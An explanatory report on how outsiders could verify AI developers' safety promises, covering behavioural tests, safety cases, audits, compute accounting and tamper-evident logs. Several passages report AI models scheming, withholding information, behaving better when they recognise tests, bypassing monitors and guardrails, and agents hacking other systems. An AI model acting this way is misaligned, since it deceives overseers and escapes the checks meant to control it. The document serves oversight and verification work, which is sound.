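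Seth and Sankarapu call a claim fragile if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias and robustness, and to show that a model has a particular capability. But they think these tests fail when used to show that a model has no deception or hidden objective, which is a "nothing else happened" claim about the inside of the model.

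A clean test record is some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, unless a model with one would never reveal it. Suppose a model with a hidden objective reveals it in 1% of tests. It would get through 100 independent tests undetected about 37% of the time, so a clean record would cut the odds that the model has such an objective to a little over a third of what they were. But nobody knows the real percentage, and it probably falls as models get better at recognising tests.

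There is evidence that this recognition already complicates results. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. The rate at which the models deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to tell when they were being tested might have affected the results. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore be greater honesty, and some may be the models behaving better because they recognised the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says more generally in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that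 results are informative about settings other than the ones tested.

Seth and Sankarapu's evidence about governance is weaker than their argument about tests. They list 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compare the model access that its accepted evidence assumes with the access that outside evaluators normally get. By their coding, every one of the 21 has at least one claim for which the two don't match. Singapore's AI Verify, a test kit with a questionnaire, comes closest to a full match because it mostly keeps to properties that tests can measure. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, gets the worst rating.

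But Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text. Their rating of SB 53 also depends heavily on interpretation. By their account, the law explicitly requires a transparency report on catastrophic risk and prompt reporting of critical incidents. They infer that the report means nothing unless the developer can rule out hidden objectives. SB 53 accepts the developer's own tests and documents, which call for no more access than outside evaluators often have. By the paper's stated definition, there should therefore be little or no gap, yet SB 53 gets the worst rating because such evidence could not prove the claims. This suggests that the laws accept weak proof, which is a real problem but a different one from demanding impossible proof. Seth and Sankarapu concede that lawmakers may have deliberately chosen to regulate how companies manage risk instead of requiring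 proof about the model.

The proposed remedy is to add evidence from inside the model, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict things such as whether an answer is deceptive. In one cited experiment, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that error rate, if the invented developer ran such a probe on one honest answer from each of its 10,000 sessions, it would get about 100 false alarms. The experiment also required access to the model's internals that outside evaluators do not have under current laws.

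Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a company would make a claim of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", for instance that it refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. An outside reviewer would then try to reproduce three kinds of internal evidence for the claim and judge it against minimum standards that the company did not set. This is a good form for a claim, but the pilot covers only claims that a set of test cases can settle, so even a successful pilot would not show that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu write that methods for looking inside models are not mature enough to close the gap alone.

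This objection mostly doesn't affect the invented developer's promise, which was to finish the tests. It would be serious if the developer also claimed that the model was safe because the tests had found nothing.

### How a safety case arranges claims and evidence

A safety case arranges the many claims a developer has to combine to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases, which come from safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case starts with one broad claim, divides it into narrower ones until each rests on evidence, and explains at every step why the narrower claims are enough to support the broader one.

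The invented developer's broad claim might be that staff can use the model without unacceptable risk. One branch of the argument would be that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. This branch depends on three claims: the tests found no such capabilities, the tests were hard enough, and the tested model is the one staff use. A reviewer can check records to see which model staff used, but must judge whether the tests were hard enough. If staff used a later checkpoint, this branch fails however good the tests were.

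In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic, which had included safety cases in some of its commitments, wrote around the same time that the cleanest argument was that models at the time could not cause a catastrophe. It added that nobody yet had an obvious way to make a safety case against certain threats once models became capable of sophisticated strategy. A developer can instead argue that its safeguards would hold even if the model were hostile. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this limits the risk only while the safeguards hold.

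OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

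The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep them inside secure test environments, monitor them live, and have runs pause automatically if they look likely to cause harm. Developers should also store transcripts of what agents do in a form that nobody can edit later. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover the invented promise, which is about staff use of a finished model.

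Some of these proposals are almost checkable as written. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist should approve a run, and that the documentation should include dissents. A reviewer could check whether those three people approved a particular run before it continued. Other proposals need to be more specific. OpenAI wants monitoring with "high recall", meaning that it catches a large share of harmful actions. To check this, a reviewer would need a specific percentage and an agreed set of actions to test the monitoring on.

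thezvi calls the proposal a good aspirational list but doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of risks, presumably because a list contains only what its writers thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That choice matters a great deal for checking, because a company could truthfully report no incidents in a month when its models had tried to escape many times.

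By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process, and it had agreed that Apollo Research would assess four claims to complement them. thezvi quotes all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They concern subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions, and are far easier to test than a general statement that OpenAI's models are safe.

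The claim that "training did not incentivize subversion" is largely a judgement about cause and effect. It requires evidence from the whole course of training, and Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint alone will not be enough to assess this kind of risk. The claim that strong tests do not elicit subversion is about events, once someone has decided what makes a test strong. The claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable is a prediction. Apollo can test it on staged cases, but not on every way a future model might conceal its reasoning.

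The remaining claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One authentic record of an attempt would refute this claim, but supporting it requires a complete account of what the models did. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, so Apollo could establish at most that those models made no attempt in those periods.

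## Choosing the records and testing that none is missing

Most of the evidence for the invented developer's five claims would come from records that its staff keep for other reasons, such as finding out why a job crashed or what a project cost. A reviewer has to decide which of these records are relevant to the promise and what each can show. She then has to check whether any are missing, which is much harder.

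### What each record can show

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts a company's information into four types, following Homewood and colleagues. Structural information, such as charters and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern safety. Procedural information includes written procedures and system documentation. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, concerns what people do in practice. Technical information includes model weights, logs and test results. Technical information is the most dangerous to share, but a reviewer who sees only policies and procedures can't tell whether anyone follows them. For example, Boeing had documented procedures for its 737 MAX aircraft, but operational audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

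For a promise like the invented developer's, the useful records include these:

| Record | What it can show | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Register of training runs | Which models the company trained, and with how many operations | Someone trains a model without registering it |
| Compute account | What the company's chips spent their time on | A job has the wrong label, or ran on other chips |
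| Test logs and transcripts | Which tests ran, when, on which checkpoint, and what the model did | Testers keep only the favourable attempts |
| Change history | Who altered code, settings or safeguards, and when | An engineer changes a running system directly |
| Access log | Who used which model, and when | Some machines keep no log |
| Sign-offs with dissents | Who approved a step, and over whose objections | People object only in conversation |
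| Board and risk-committee minutes | What directors knew when they decided | The minutes give the decision without the argument |
| Exceptions | When the company waived its own rule, and for whom | Staff depart from the rule without asking |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and how the company responded | Nobody noticed, or nobody called it an incident |

If a sign-off form has no space for dissent, a unanimous decision looks the same as one made over three objections. The hypothetical developer should include its list of exempt test sessions in its file of exceptions.

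Gomez and colleagues suggest a test for each kind of record. In committee minutes, an auditor looks for any model that the company deployed despite unresolved safety concerns. For the safety framework, she looks for a documented case in which it stopped or materially changed a decision. If she finds none, the company may still be following its framework, since every decision so far may have been easy. But she has no evidence that the company would follow it when doing so is difficult.

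### Internal audit

Many large companies already have an internal audit team that checks records like these. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the team's place in the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing duties. The staff who build and run the products are the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in areas such as compliance and security form the second line, which supports and challenges the first. Internal audit, the third line, evaluates whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work. It reports directly to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee, so that senior managers don't control what the board hears.

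At the invented developer, an engineer would register each training run and the safety officer would sign off the tests. An internal auditor would check that the register is complete and that the officer really signed. Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the company's data, systems and staff, which is more than outside reviewers usually get.

Internal audit is not an outside check, because the auditors work for the company and report to a board that is responsible for the company's success. Schuett warns that senior management can gain undue influence over internal audit, and Gomez and colleagues note that outsiders may see it as "marking one's own homework". A company can hire an outside firm to do its internal audit, but that firm works for the same board and may also hope to sell the company consulting.

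There is a trade-off between an auditor's access and her credibility. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, without inspecting the sensitive evidence behind them. An internal auditor could have inspected that evidence, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe her. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists but can keep the most sensitive material in house. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has a similar structure. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is expected to have an internal team check its safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and an independent board committee receive reports from both.

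Internal audits of high-risk areas typically happen once a year, which is slow for the AI industry. Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days and suggest adding continuous auditing, in which software checks the controls all the time. This would especially help the search for missing records, because people can explain a recent gap much more easily than one from months ago.

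### Serial numbers and second records

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects states' nuclear facilities, distinguishes between verifying that a state's declarations are correct and verifying that they are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds on this distinction for AI. A reviewer can test whether a list is correct by picking entries and checking them, but those checks won't show whether an entry is missing.

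One simple method is to number the records. Suppose the invented developer gives every dangerous-capability test a serial number, and its file runs from 1 to 140 without numbers 52 and 97. The reviewer knows that two results are missing and can ask for them.

The developer has to number each test run before it starts. Suppose the model fails a certain test half the time, and a tester runs it five times but files only a pass. She will have a pass to file about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97), and if she numbers runs only when she files them, the sequence will have no gap. Numbering also fails if someone can later renumber the records or delete the last ones, since a list that ends at 140 looks the same whether or not there was a run 141. The developer could guard against such deletions by sending the latest number to an outsider every day.

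A reviewer can't use serial numbers to find a test or training run that nobody numbered. For that, the reviewer needs a second record that a different team made for a different purpose. A training run, for example, uses electricity, storage for checkpoints and part of somebody's budget. If someone at the invented developer used the model too early on a machine with no access log, the weights still had to be copied to that machine, so the storage team's record of file copies should show a transfer before the signature. The two records have to be independent, because if the same software writes both, a job that bypasses the software will be missing from both.

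Staff memories are another record to check a company's declarations against. Baker and colleagues say that a large undeclared run in a known data centre would be known to the researchers and engineers who worked on it, the executives who ordered it, and the staff who manage the machines. They suggest asking employees to check the company's declarations about their own work, since an employee may know something that contradicts a declaration without realising that anything is wrong. They caution that a determined organisation might defeat this check by dividing up the work and choosing loyal enough staff.

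If two teams keep overlapping lists, a reviewer can estimate how many items are missing from both. Suppose the invented developer's security team has recorded 40 incidents and its researchers have recorded 30, with 24 on both lists. The security team caught 24 of the researchers' 30, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all incidents, there were about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so both teams probably missed about four. This estimate assumes that the teams find incidents independently. Both will tend to notice the obvious ones, so the true number missing is probably higher.

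Estimates like this would be useful because the known counts of incidents involving AI agents differ enormously. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 used non-public information from four companies to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In September, Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models bypassed monitors and guardrails. OpenAI had recently disclosed six examples of concerning behaviour. The difference doesn't prove that the companies hid anything serious, since the incidents reportedly arose in internal safety testing, mostly caused no known harm, and may include many trivial ones. But an outsider can't tell whether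 the published cases are most of the serious ones or a small sample. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, which would at least give a reviewer a list to test.

Records can also be complete for only part of what a company does. METR estimated in October 2026 that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Even perfect records of one week also can't show what happened in other weeks. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to a single week, although the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months. OpenAI's own report touched on the full two months, but in less depth.

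### Accounting for every chip-hour

For some resources the total is known, so a reviewer can check whether the recorded uses add up to it. Computing power suits this method because large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a dataset or an algorithm. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip available for one hour) remain for a violation.

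Suppose the invented developer has 50,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 108 million chip-hours (50,000 × 90 × 24), which the developer divides in its records as follows.

| Use by the invented developer | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered training | 91.8 | 85% |
| Serving models to users | 10.8 | 10% |
| Idle time and repair | 3.24 | 3% |
| Unexplained | 2.16 | 2% |
| Total | 108 | 100% |

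The reviewer assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. In the unexplained time, the developer's chips could then have performed 2.16 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14, or about 3 × 10^24, operations. A run above the threshold of 10^26 needs about 32 times as many, so the developer could not have fitted a whole unregistered run above the threshold into that time.

The company could still have broken its promise within the gap of 3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold counts earlier training, so that much more training would take any model that already has about 9.7 × 10^25 operations to the threshold or past it. A reviewer should therefore look for models just below the threshold and trace what happened to their weights. Even a model well below the threshold could be trained substantially further with 3 × 10^24 operations, which might give it dangerous abilities that nobody has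 tested.

She should also look at how the unexplained time is distributed. If it is spread evenly, it comes to about half an hour per chip per day, which restarts and failed jobs might well explain. But the same total could come from 1,000 chips running nonstop for the whole quarter, which would need a much better explanation.

The assumed chip speed could be far from the true speed. Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to work out how fast a chip is computing, even from measurements such as its power use, and that chips run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical maximum. If the invented developer's chips have a maximum of 10^15 operations a second and ran at 90% of it, the gap would amount to about 7 × 10^24 operations. A whole run above the threshold would still need at least about 14 times as many.

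The time that looks explained is a bigger problem. At the assumed speed, the registered training comes to about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If the developer's engineers had reached 5 × 10^14 operations a second, they could have done that training in 73.4 million chip-hours. That would have left 18.4 million chip-hours in the "registered training" line, enough for another 3.3 × 10^25 operations, or about ten times the visible gap.

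One method Baker and colleagues propose is to assume that the declared work ran about as efficiently as it could have, and to treat any additional time as unexplained. This closes the loophole but creates false alarms, because an honest developer with slower software could not account for millions of chip-hours. They suggest basing the assumption on the efficiency achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the developer reach it. A verifier could also re-run parts of the declared training to check that it happened as described.

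Compute accounting is not ready for routine use against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues expect that companies and states could get around the technical measures until substantial research is done, though their working paper has not had formal peer review. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that hardware verify every workload without revealing its contents, so that a developer could prove the operations add up to its data centres' capacity. But both works are partly about treaties between states. A reviewer who can read a company's job records and talk to its engineers may learn a good deal without new hardware.

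A 2% gap alone would not be evidence of a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification and then, if necessary, investigating particular sites or staff more closely. More intrusive checks could follow and, in extreme cases, a pause in some or all of the computing. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a developer from using many small gaps to commit a large violation. The hypothetical developer could gain about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year from a 2% gap every quarter.

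### Work that escapes the records

Chips that the developer rents elsewhere aren't counted in the 108 million chip-hours. The developer would need about 32,000 rented chips to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days at the assumed speed. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, these would cost about $140 million. Invoices and contracts should reveal a sum like that. But the last 10^24 operations for the checkpoint just below the threshold would cost only about $1.4 million, which might go unnoticed in a large company's cloud bill.

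Cloud providers could help, since they have their own records of who used their chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that providers might want to show which models customers trained on their chips, as evidence that nobody used the chips for large unreported runs. The providers would have to do this without exposing customers' data or trade secrets. A developer could spread a run across several providers or small data centres, so a reviewer would need statements from all of them.

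Mislabelled jobs are harder to find because they leave no gap in the total. If the hypothetical developer recorded training as serving, the total would still be 108 million hours. The 10.8 million serving hours amount to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, five times as many as the unexplained time. The reviewer could compare those hours with billing records to see whether the models produced that much text. She could also check whether chips listed as idle were drawing as much power as working ones.

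Hardware may eventually make mislabelling harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could sign measurements of their own activity and help distinguish training from deployment. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying jobs from measurements such as power use will probably be difficult if a state is trying to deceive the verifier. They see more promise in limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, leaving enough to answer users but too little to train efficiently across many groups.

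Decisions that people make in conversation leave no record, but their effects often do. If staff start using a model, somebody must have allowed it, and a reviewer can ask for the sign-off. Software that blocks a model from loading until someone signs off on it would ensure that the decision is recorded. Decisions not to do something are much harder to detect. If a manager tells a tester not to bother with one more test, nothing changes in any system and no expected document is missing, so the reviewer will probably learn of it only if the manager or the tester tells her.

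### How long to keep the records

Many companies delete logs on a schedule, which especially weakens a claim that nothing happened before a certain date. If the invented developer deletes its access logs after 30 days, a reviewer who arrives at the end of the quarter will find only the last month's sessions and none of the entries from before the signature, which she needs most. Anthropic could trace its models' break-ins back to April 2026 only because it still had the records at the end of July.

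Gomez and colleagues describe this problem in a sample audit finding, in which routine deletion removes key data before an investigation. Their sample recommendation is to keep data from flagged sessions for a period such as 90 days. Routine deletion could still remove data from sessions that nobody recognised as suspicious at the time.

Privacy is a much better reason than cost for deleting usage data. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it with a large model. But what people type into a model can include medical details or state secrets, and anything a company stores can leak. Some AI companies let customers choose to have no data kept.

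Baker and colleagues describe several compromises. The company could keep data for only a few days unless a discrepancy turns up, or let customers store their own data and submit it on request. It could also keep a random sample, which the verifier would choose so that the company couldn't pick flattering records. The company would send the verifier a hash (a short fingerprint) of each record, and the verifier would select which records to keep without seeing their contents.

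A random sample is good for finding common problems but would probably miss a single session held before the signature. To show whether anyone used the model that early, the invented developer would need only the time, the user and the checkpoint for every session, so it could delete what staff typed. The remaining records would reveal far less about people's work. But nobody could later investigate how the model behaved in those sessions, and the developer can't know in advance which ones will matter.

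Legal risk can make a company write less down and delete records sooner. But deleting records during a dispute looks like concealment, and some laws set minimum retention periods. A fixed, published deletion schedule that the company suspends whenever an incident or review begins is probably easier to defend than case-by-case decisions.

Even an accidental deletion can do a lot of damage if the company under investigation controls the evidence. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times and other publishers were searching OpenAI's training data for their clients' articles, on computers that OpenAI had provided. According to the Romanian news article *OpenAI, în centrul unei controverse*, the lawyers told a court that OpenAI's engineers had erased data from the search after more than 150 hours of work on it. OpenAI recovered some of the data, but the lawyers said they couldn't use it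 in that form. This is the publishers' account, and it doesn't establish that the deletion was deliberate. A second copy outside OpenAI's control would have spared the lawyers from starting again.

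## Making records that cannot be altered unnoticed

A company can usually change its own records without anyone noticing, because it controls the computers that store them. It could give an outsider a full copy every night, but the records contain trade secrets, private conversations and details that would help an attacker. Cryptography avoids most of this problem. The company keeps the records and hands over a few dozen bytes at a time, which let an outsider detect whether the files are later altered or destroyed, though they can't prevent it.

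### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a one-line sign-off or the weights of a large model. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Two files could in principle share a hash, but nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256, and trial and error would take around 2^128 attempts. So an outsider who holds a record's hash can tell whether the company later shows her the same record. For this check to work, the company has to keep the file exactly as it was when it was hashed.

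A hash doesn't identify who made the record, so the record also needs a digital signature. The signer has two matching keys, which are long numbers. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Her software uses the private key to compute a signature for the record, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this record. It doesn't show when the record was signed, because the signer can set her computer's clock to any date.

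To date a record, the company sends the record's hash to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result without seeing the record. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) uses a standard protocol for this in a system that records the work of AI agents, so that the dates don't depend on the clocks of the machines being recorded. The timestamp prevents the company from backdating a record, but the company could still get timestamps for two contradictory records on the same day and later show only the more flattering one. To rule that out, outsiders need a way to fix the whole list of records in place.

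### Chains and trees of hashes

An append-only log is a list that its keeper can add to but can't otherwise change without detection. The simplest kind is a chain, in which each step hashes the new entry together with the result of the step before. In the version by Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, the chain starts from h₀, a string of zeros, and continues:

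hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here H is the hash function, eₙ is the nth entry, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Changing the fifth entry changes h₅, which changes h₆, and so on to the end. Kao proves that two different lists cannot end in the same value unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash. If two different lists do end in the same value, tracing the steps backwards from it leads to one where different inputs gave the same output.

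This protects the log only if somebody outside the company holds the latest value. Otherwise, a developer that changed the fifth of 100 entries could recompute the later values in well under a millisecond and make the chain consistent again. Even an intruder who recomputed nothing could alter the last entry unnoticed, because there is no later entry to check it against. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain alone revealed every edit except the one to the final entry. It presumably revealed the other nine because the later values had not been updated, and a company rewriting its own log would update them.

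Chains are also slow to check. To show that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million, the company has to supply everything that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, known as the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two kinds of hash like this:

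leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that prevent anyone from passing off a node as an entry.

A log with seven entries has seven leaf hashes, a to g. Hashing a with b gives ab, c with d gives cd, and e with f gives ef. Next, ab with cd gives abcd, and ef with the leftover g gives efg. The root is the hash of abcd with efg. To prove to a reviewer who holds the root that the third entry is in the log, the company gives her that entry and the hashes d, ab and efg. She hashes the entry to get c, then c with d to get cd, ab with cd to get abcd, and abcd with efg. If the result matches the root she holds, the entry was in the log when the company computed that root, and she has not needed to see any other entry.

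Doubling the log adds only one hash to this proof of inclusion. A full tree with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels of pairs, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

The reviewer also wants to know that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, when she saved its root, abcd, and has seven today. The company sends her efg. She hashes abcd and efg together, and if the result is today's root, yesterday's four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The proof is slightly longer if yesterday's log had three entries, because the old root was then the hash of ab with c. The company sends c, d, ab and efg. She first checks that ab and c give the old root, then uses them with d and efg to rebuild today's root. Laurie and colleagues show that a proof of consistency needs at most one hash more than the number of levels. For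 1,048,576 entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

### Fixing a result now and revealing it later

A company that publishes the hash of a secret record can reveal the record's contents if they are easy to guess. If the record consists of the word "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. A longer record may not be much safer. If a sign-off contains one of 20 names, one of two outcomes and a time to the second on a known day, there are about 3.5 million possibilities (20 × 2 × 86,400), and a laptop can try them all in seconds.

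A hash commitment stops outsiders from identifying a record by hashing guesses. The company picks a 32-byte random number r, publishes H(r ‖ record), and keeps both r and the record secret. An outsider testing the guess "pass" would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values. Later the company reveals r and the record, and anyone can recompute the hash. The company cannot reveal a different record instead, because it would need a second input with the same hash. Log entries also need random numbers, because a proof of inclusion contains the hashes of neighbouring entries.

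Suppose that the invented developer's safety officer signs off the new model at 14:05 on 3 March. Her record identifies the tested checkpoint by its hash, lists the 140 tests, and includes an objection from one tester. The developer's software adds a random number and computes the hash commitment, and the officer signs it. A timestamping authority dates it, and the developer enters it in its log. Staff and outsiders learn only that the log has a new entry. At the end of the quarter, a reviewer asks for the record, and the developer gives her the file, the random number, the officer's signature, the timestamp and a proof of inclusion. She then does the following:

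1. She hashes the random number with the file and compares the result with the log entry.
2. She checks the signature with the officer's public key and the timestamp with the authority's.
3. She follows the proof of inclusion up to a root that someone outside the developer has held since March.

If all this works, the reviewer can tell that the developer hasn't changed the sign-off since 3 March or removed the tester's objection. The reviewer still doesn't know whether the tests were any good, or whether somebody used the model on 2 March without recording it.

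The invented developer could also cheat by entering two hash commitments for the same decision, one to an approval and one to a refusal, and later opening whichever suits it. The log therefore needs a rule that each decision gets one numbered entry and that the developer must open any entry a reviewer picks. An entry it can't open should count against it, because otherwise the developer could hide a record by losing the file. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes this kind of arrangement for checking what ran in a data centre. The verifier receives signed hashes of the evidence, the operator keeps the evidence, and the verifier can later demand that the operator submit a random part of it to a secure environment for evaluation. If the operator had lost or altered 1% of its records, opening 300 at random would reveal at least one of them about 95% of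 the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

Anthropic (2026) already uses published hashes of this kind for a different purpose. Its Claude models look for security flaws in open-source software, and publishing the details before a flaw is fixed would help attackers. So Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding first and the details later. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a reader can download the file for a revealed finding, hash it and compare the result with the published hash. The file includes the flaw's description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time, so Anthropic can't later improve Claude's original rating without changing the hash.

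Findings that Anthropic withdraws stay on the list, which is good because a company could otherwise publish many guesses and delete the wrong ones. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic states that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outside timestamp for each entry would fix that.

### Why the company can't be the only keeper

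Anthropic also controls the web page with the list. A reader can detect a rewritten entry only if somebody kept an older copy, and people sometimes keep one by accident. The day after the dashboard appeared in May 2026, Coopersmith quoted its headline count of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in a message to a public mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026), and Anthropic cannot edit that message. But a company's safety records need a more dependable safeguard than copies that outsiders happen to keep.

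Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, is the best working precedent. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a certain key belongs to that site. Certification authorities issue these certificates, and a careless or hacked authority might issue one for the bank's address to a criminal. Before the public logs existed, the bank could easily have missed this.

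Under Certificate Transparency, anyone can submit a certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Browsers can refuse certificates that come without one, so an authority has a strong reason to log every certificate it issues. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. If an operator has signed a receipt but can't later prove that the log includes the certificate, the receipt is evidence against the operator. Laurie and colleagues point out that the scheme lets the people affected find a bad certificate but doesn't prevent an authority from issuing one. It protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

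An AI company's log would lack one of the main strengths of this scheme. A bank can recognise a false certificate because the log's entries are public and the bank knows which certificates it ordered. The AI company's log would consist mostly of hash commitments, and an outsider couldn't tell from those whether anything was wrong. Somebody with access to the records would have to open the commitments. The browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates is easier to copy. The hypothetical developer's servers could refuse to load a model's weights unless the request came with a receipt from the log.

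Certificate Transparency also has a known gap, because a dishonest operator could keep two versions of its log and show them to different people. For example, the invented developer might show a regulator a log that dates the sign-off 3 March and show its staff one that dates it 10 March. Each version would pass every test of inclusion and consistency. Laurie and colleagues accept that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy to others. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither the chain nor the tree revealed any of ten such split histories, but comparing the histories with roots recorded elsewhere revealed all ten.

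Independent witnesses can close most of this gap, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili includes them in *NovaFabric*. Each witness remembers the last root it signed. When the company presents a new root, the witness signs it only after checking a proof that it is consistent with the old one. Reviewers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose the invented developer has five witnesses and reviewers require three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so the developer could show two versions only if a witness were willing to sign both. If reviewers require four signatures, any two groups share at least three members, so the developer would need three dishonest witnesses. However, two witnesses with broken computers could then stop the log.

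A witness handles only hashes, so an insurer, a university, a competitor or the company's own employees could do the job. If the company worries that the number of new entries reveals how busy it is, it could add dummy entries and publish one root an hour, regardless of how many real entries there are.

Another option is to publish each root on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust. Where the parties have agreed on an auditor, as is normal when a company is under review, they think a log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler.

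### What such logs cost for AI systems

Researchers built several logs of this kind for AI systems in 2026 and measured how long it takes to record one event. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports a typical time of about 22 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with a quarter of a microsecond without the protection. Nobody would notice this roughly 90-fold increase, because a single step by an AI model usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Storage isn't a serious obstacle either. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for an ordinary log.

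These figures measure how fast a computer can hash and sign a record, but not how fast it can store one safely. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that the harder question is when a system may truthfully confirm that evidence exists. When a program writes a record, the operating system normally holds it in memory for a while before putting it on the disk. If the AI system acts and the machine crashes before the record reaches the disk, the record of that action is lost, and hashing cannot recover it.

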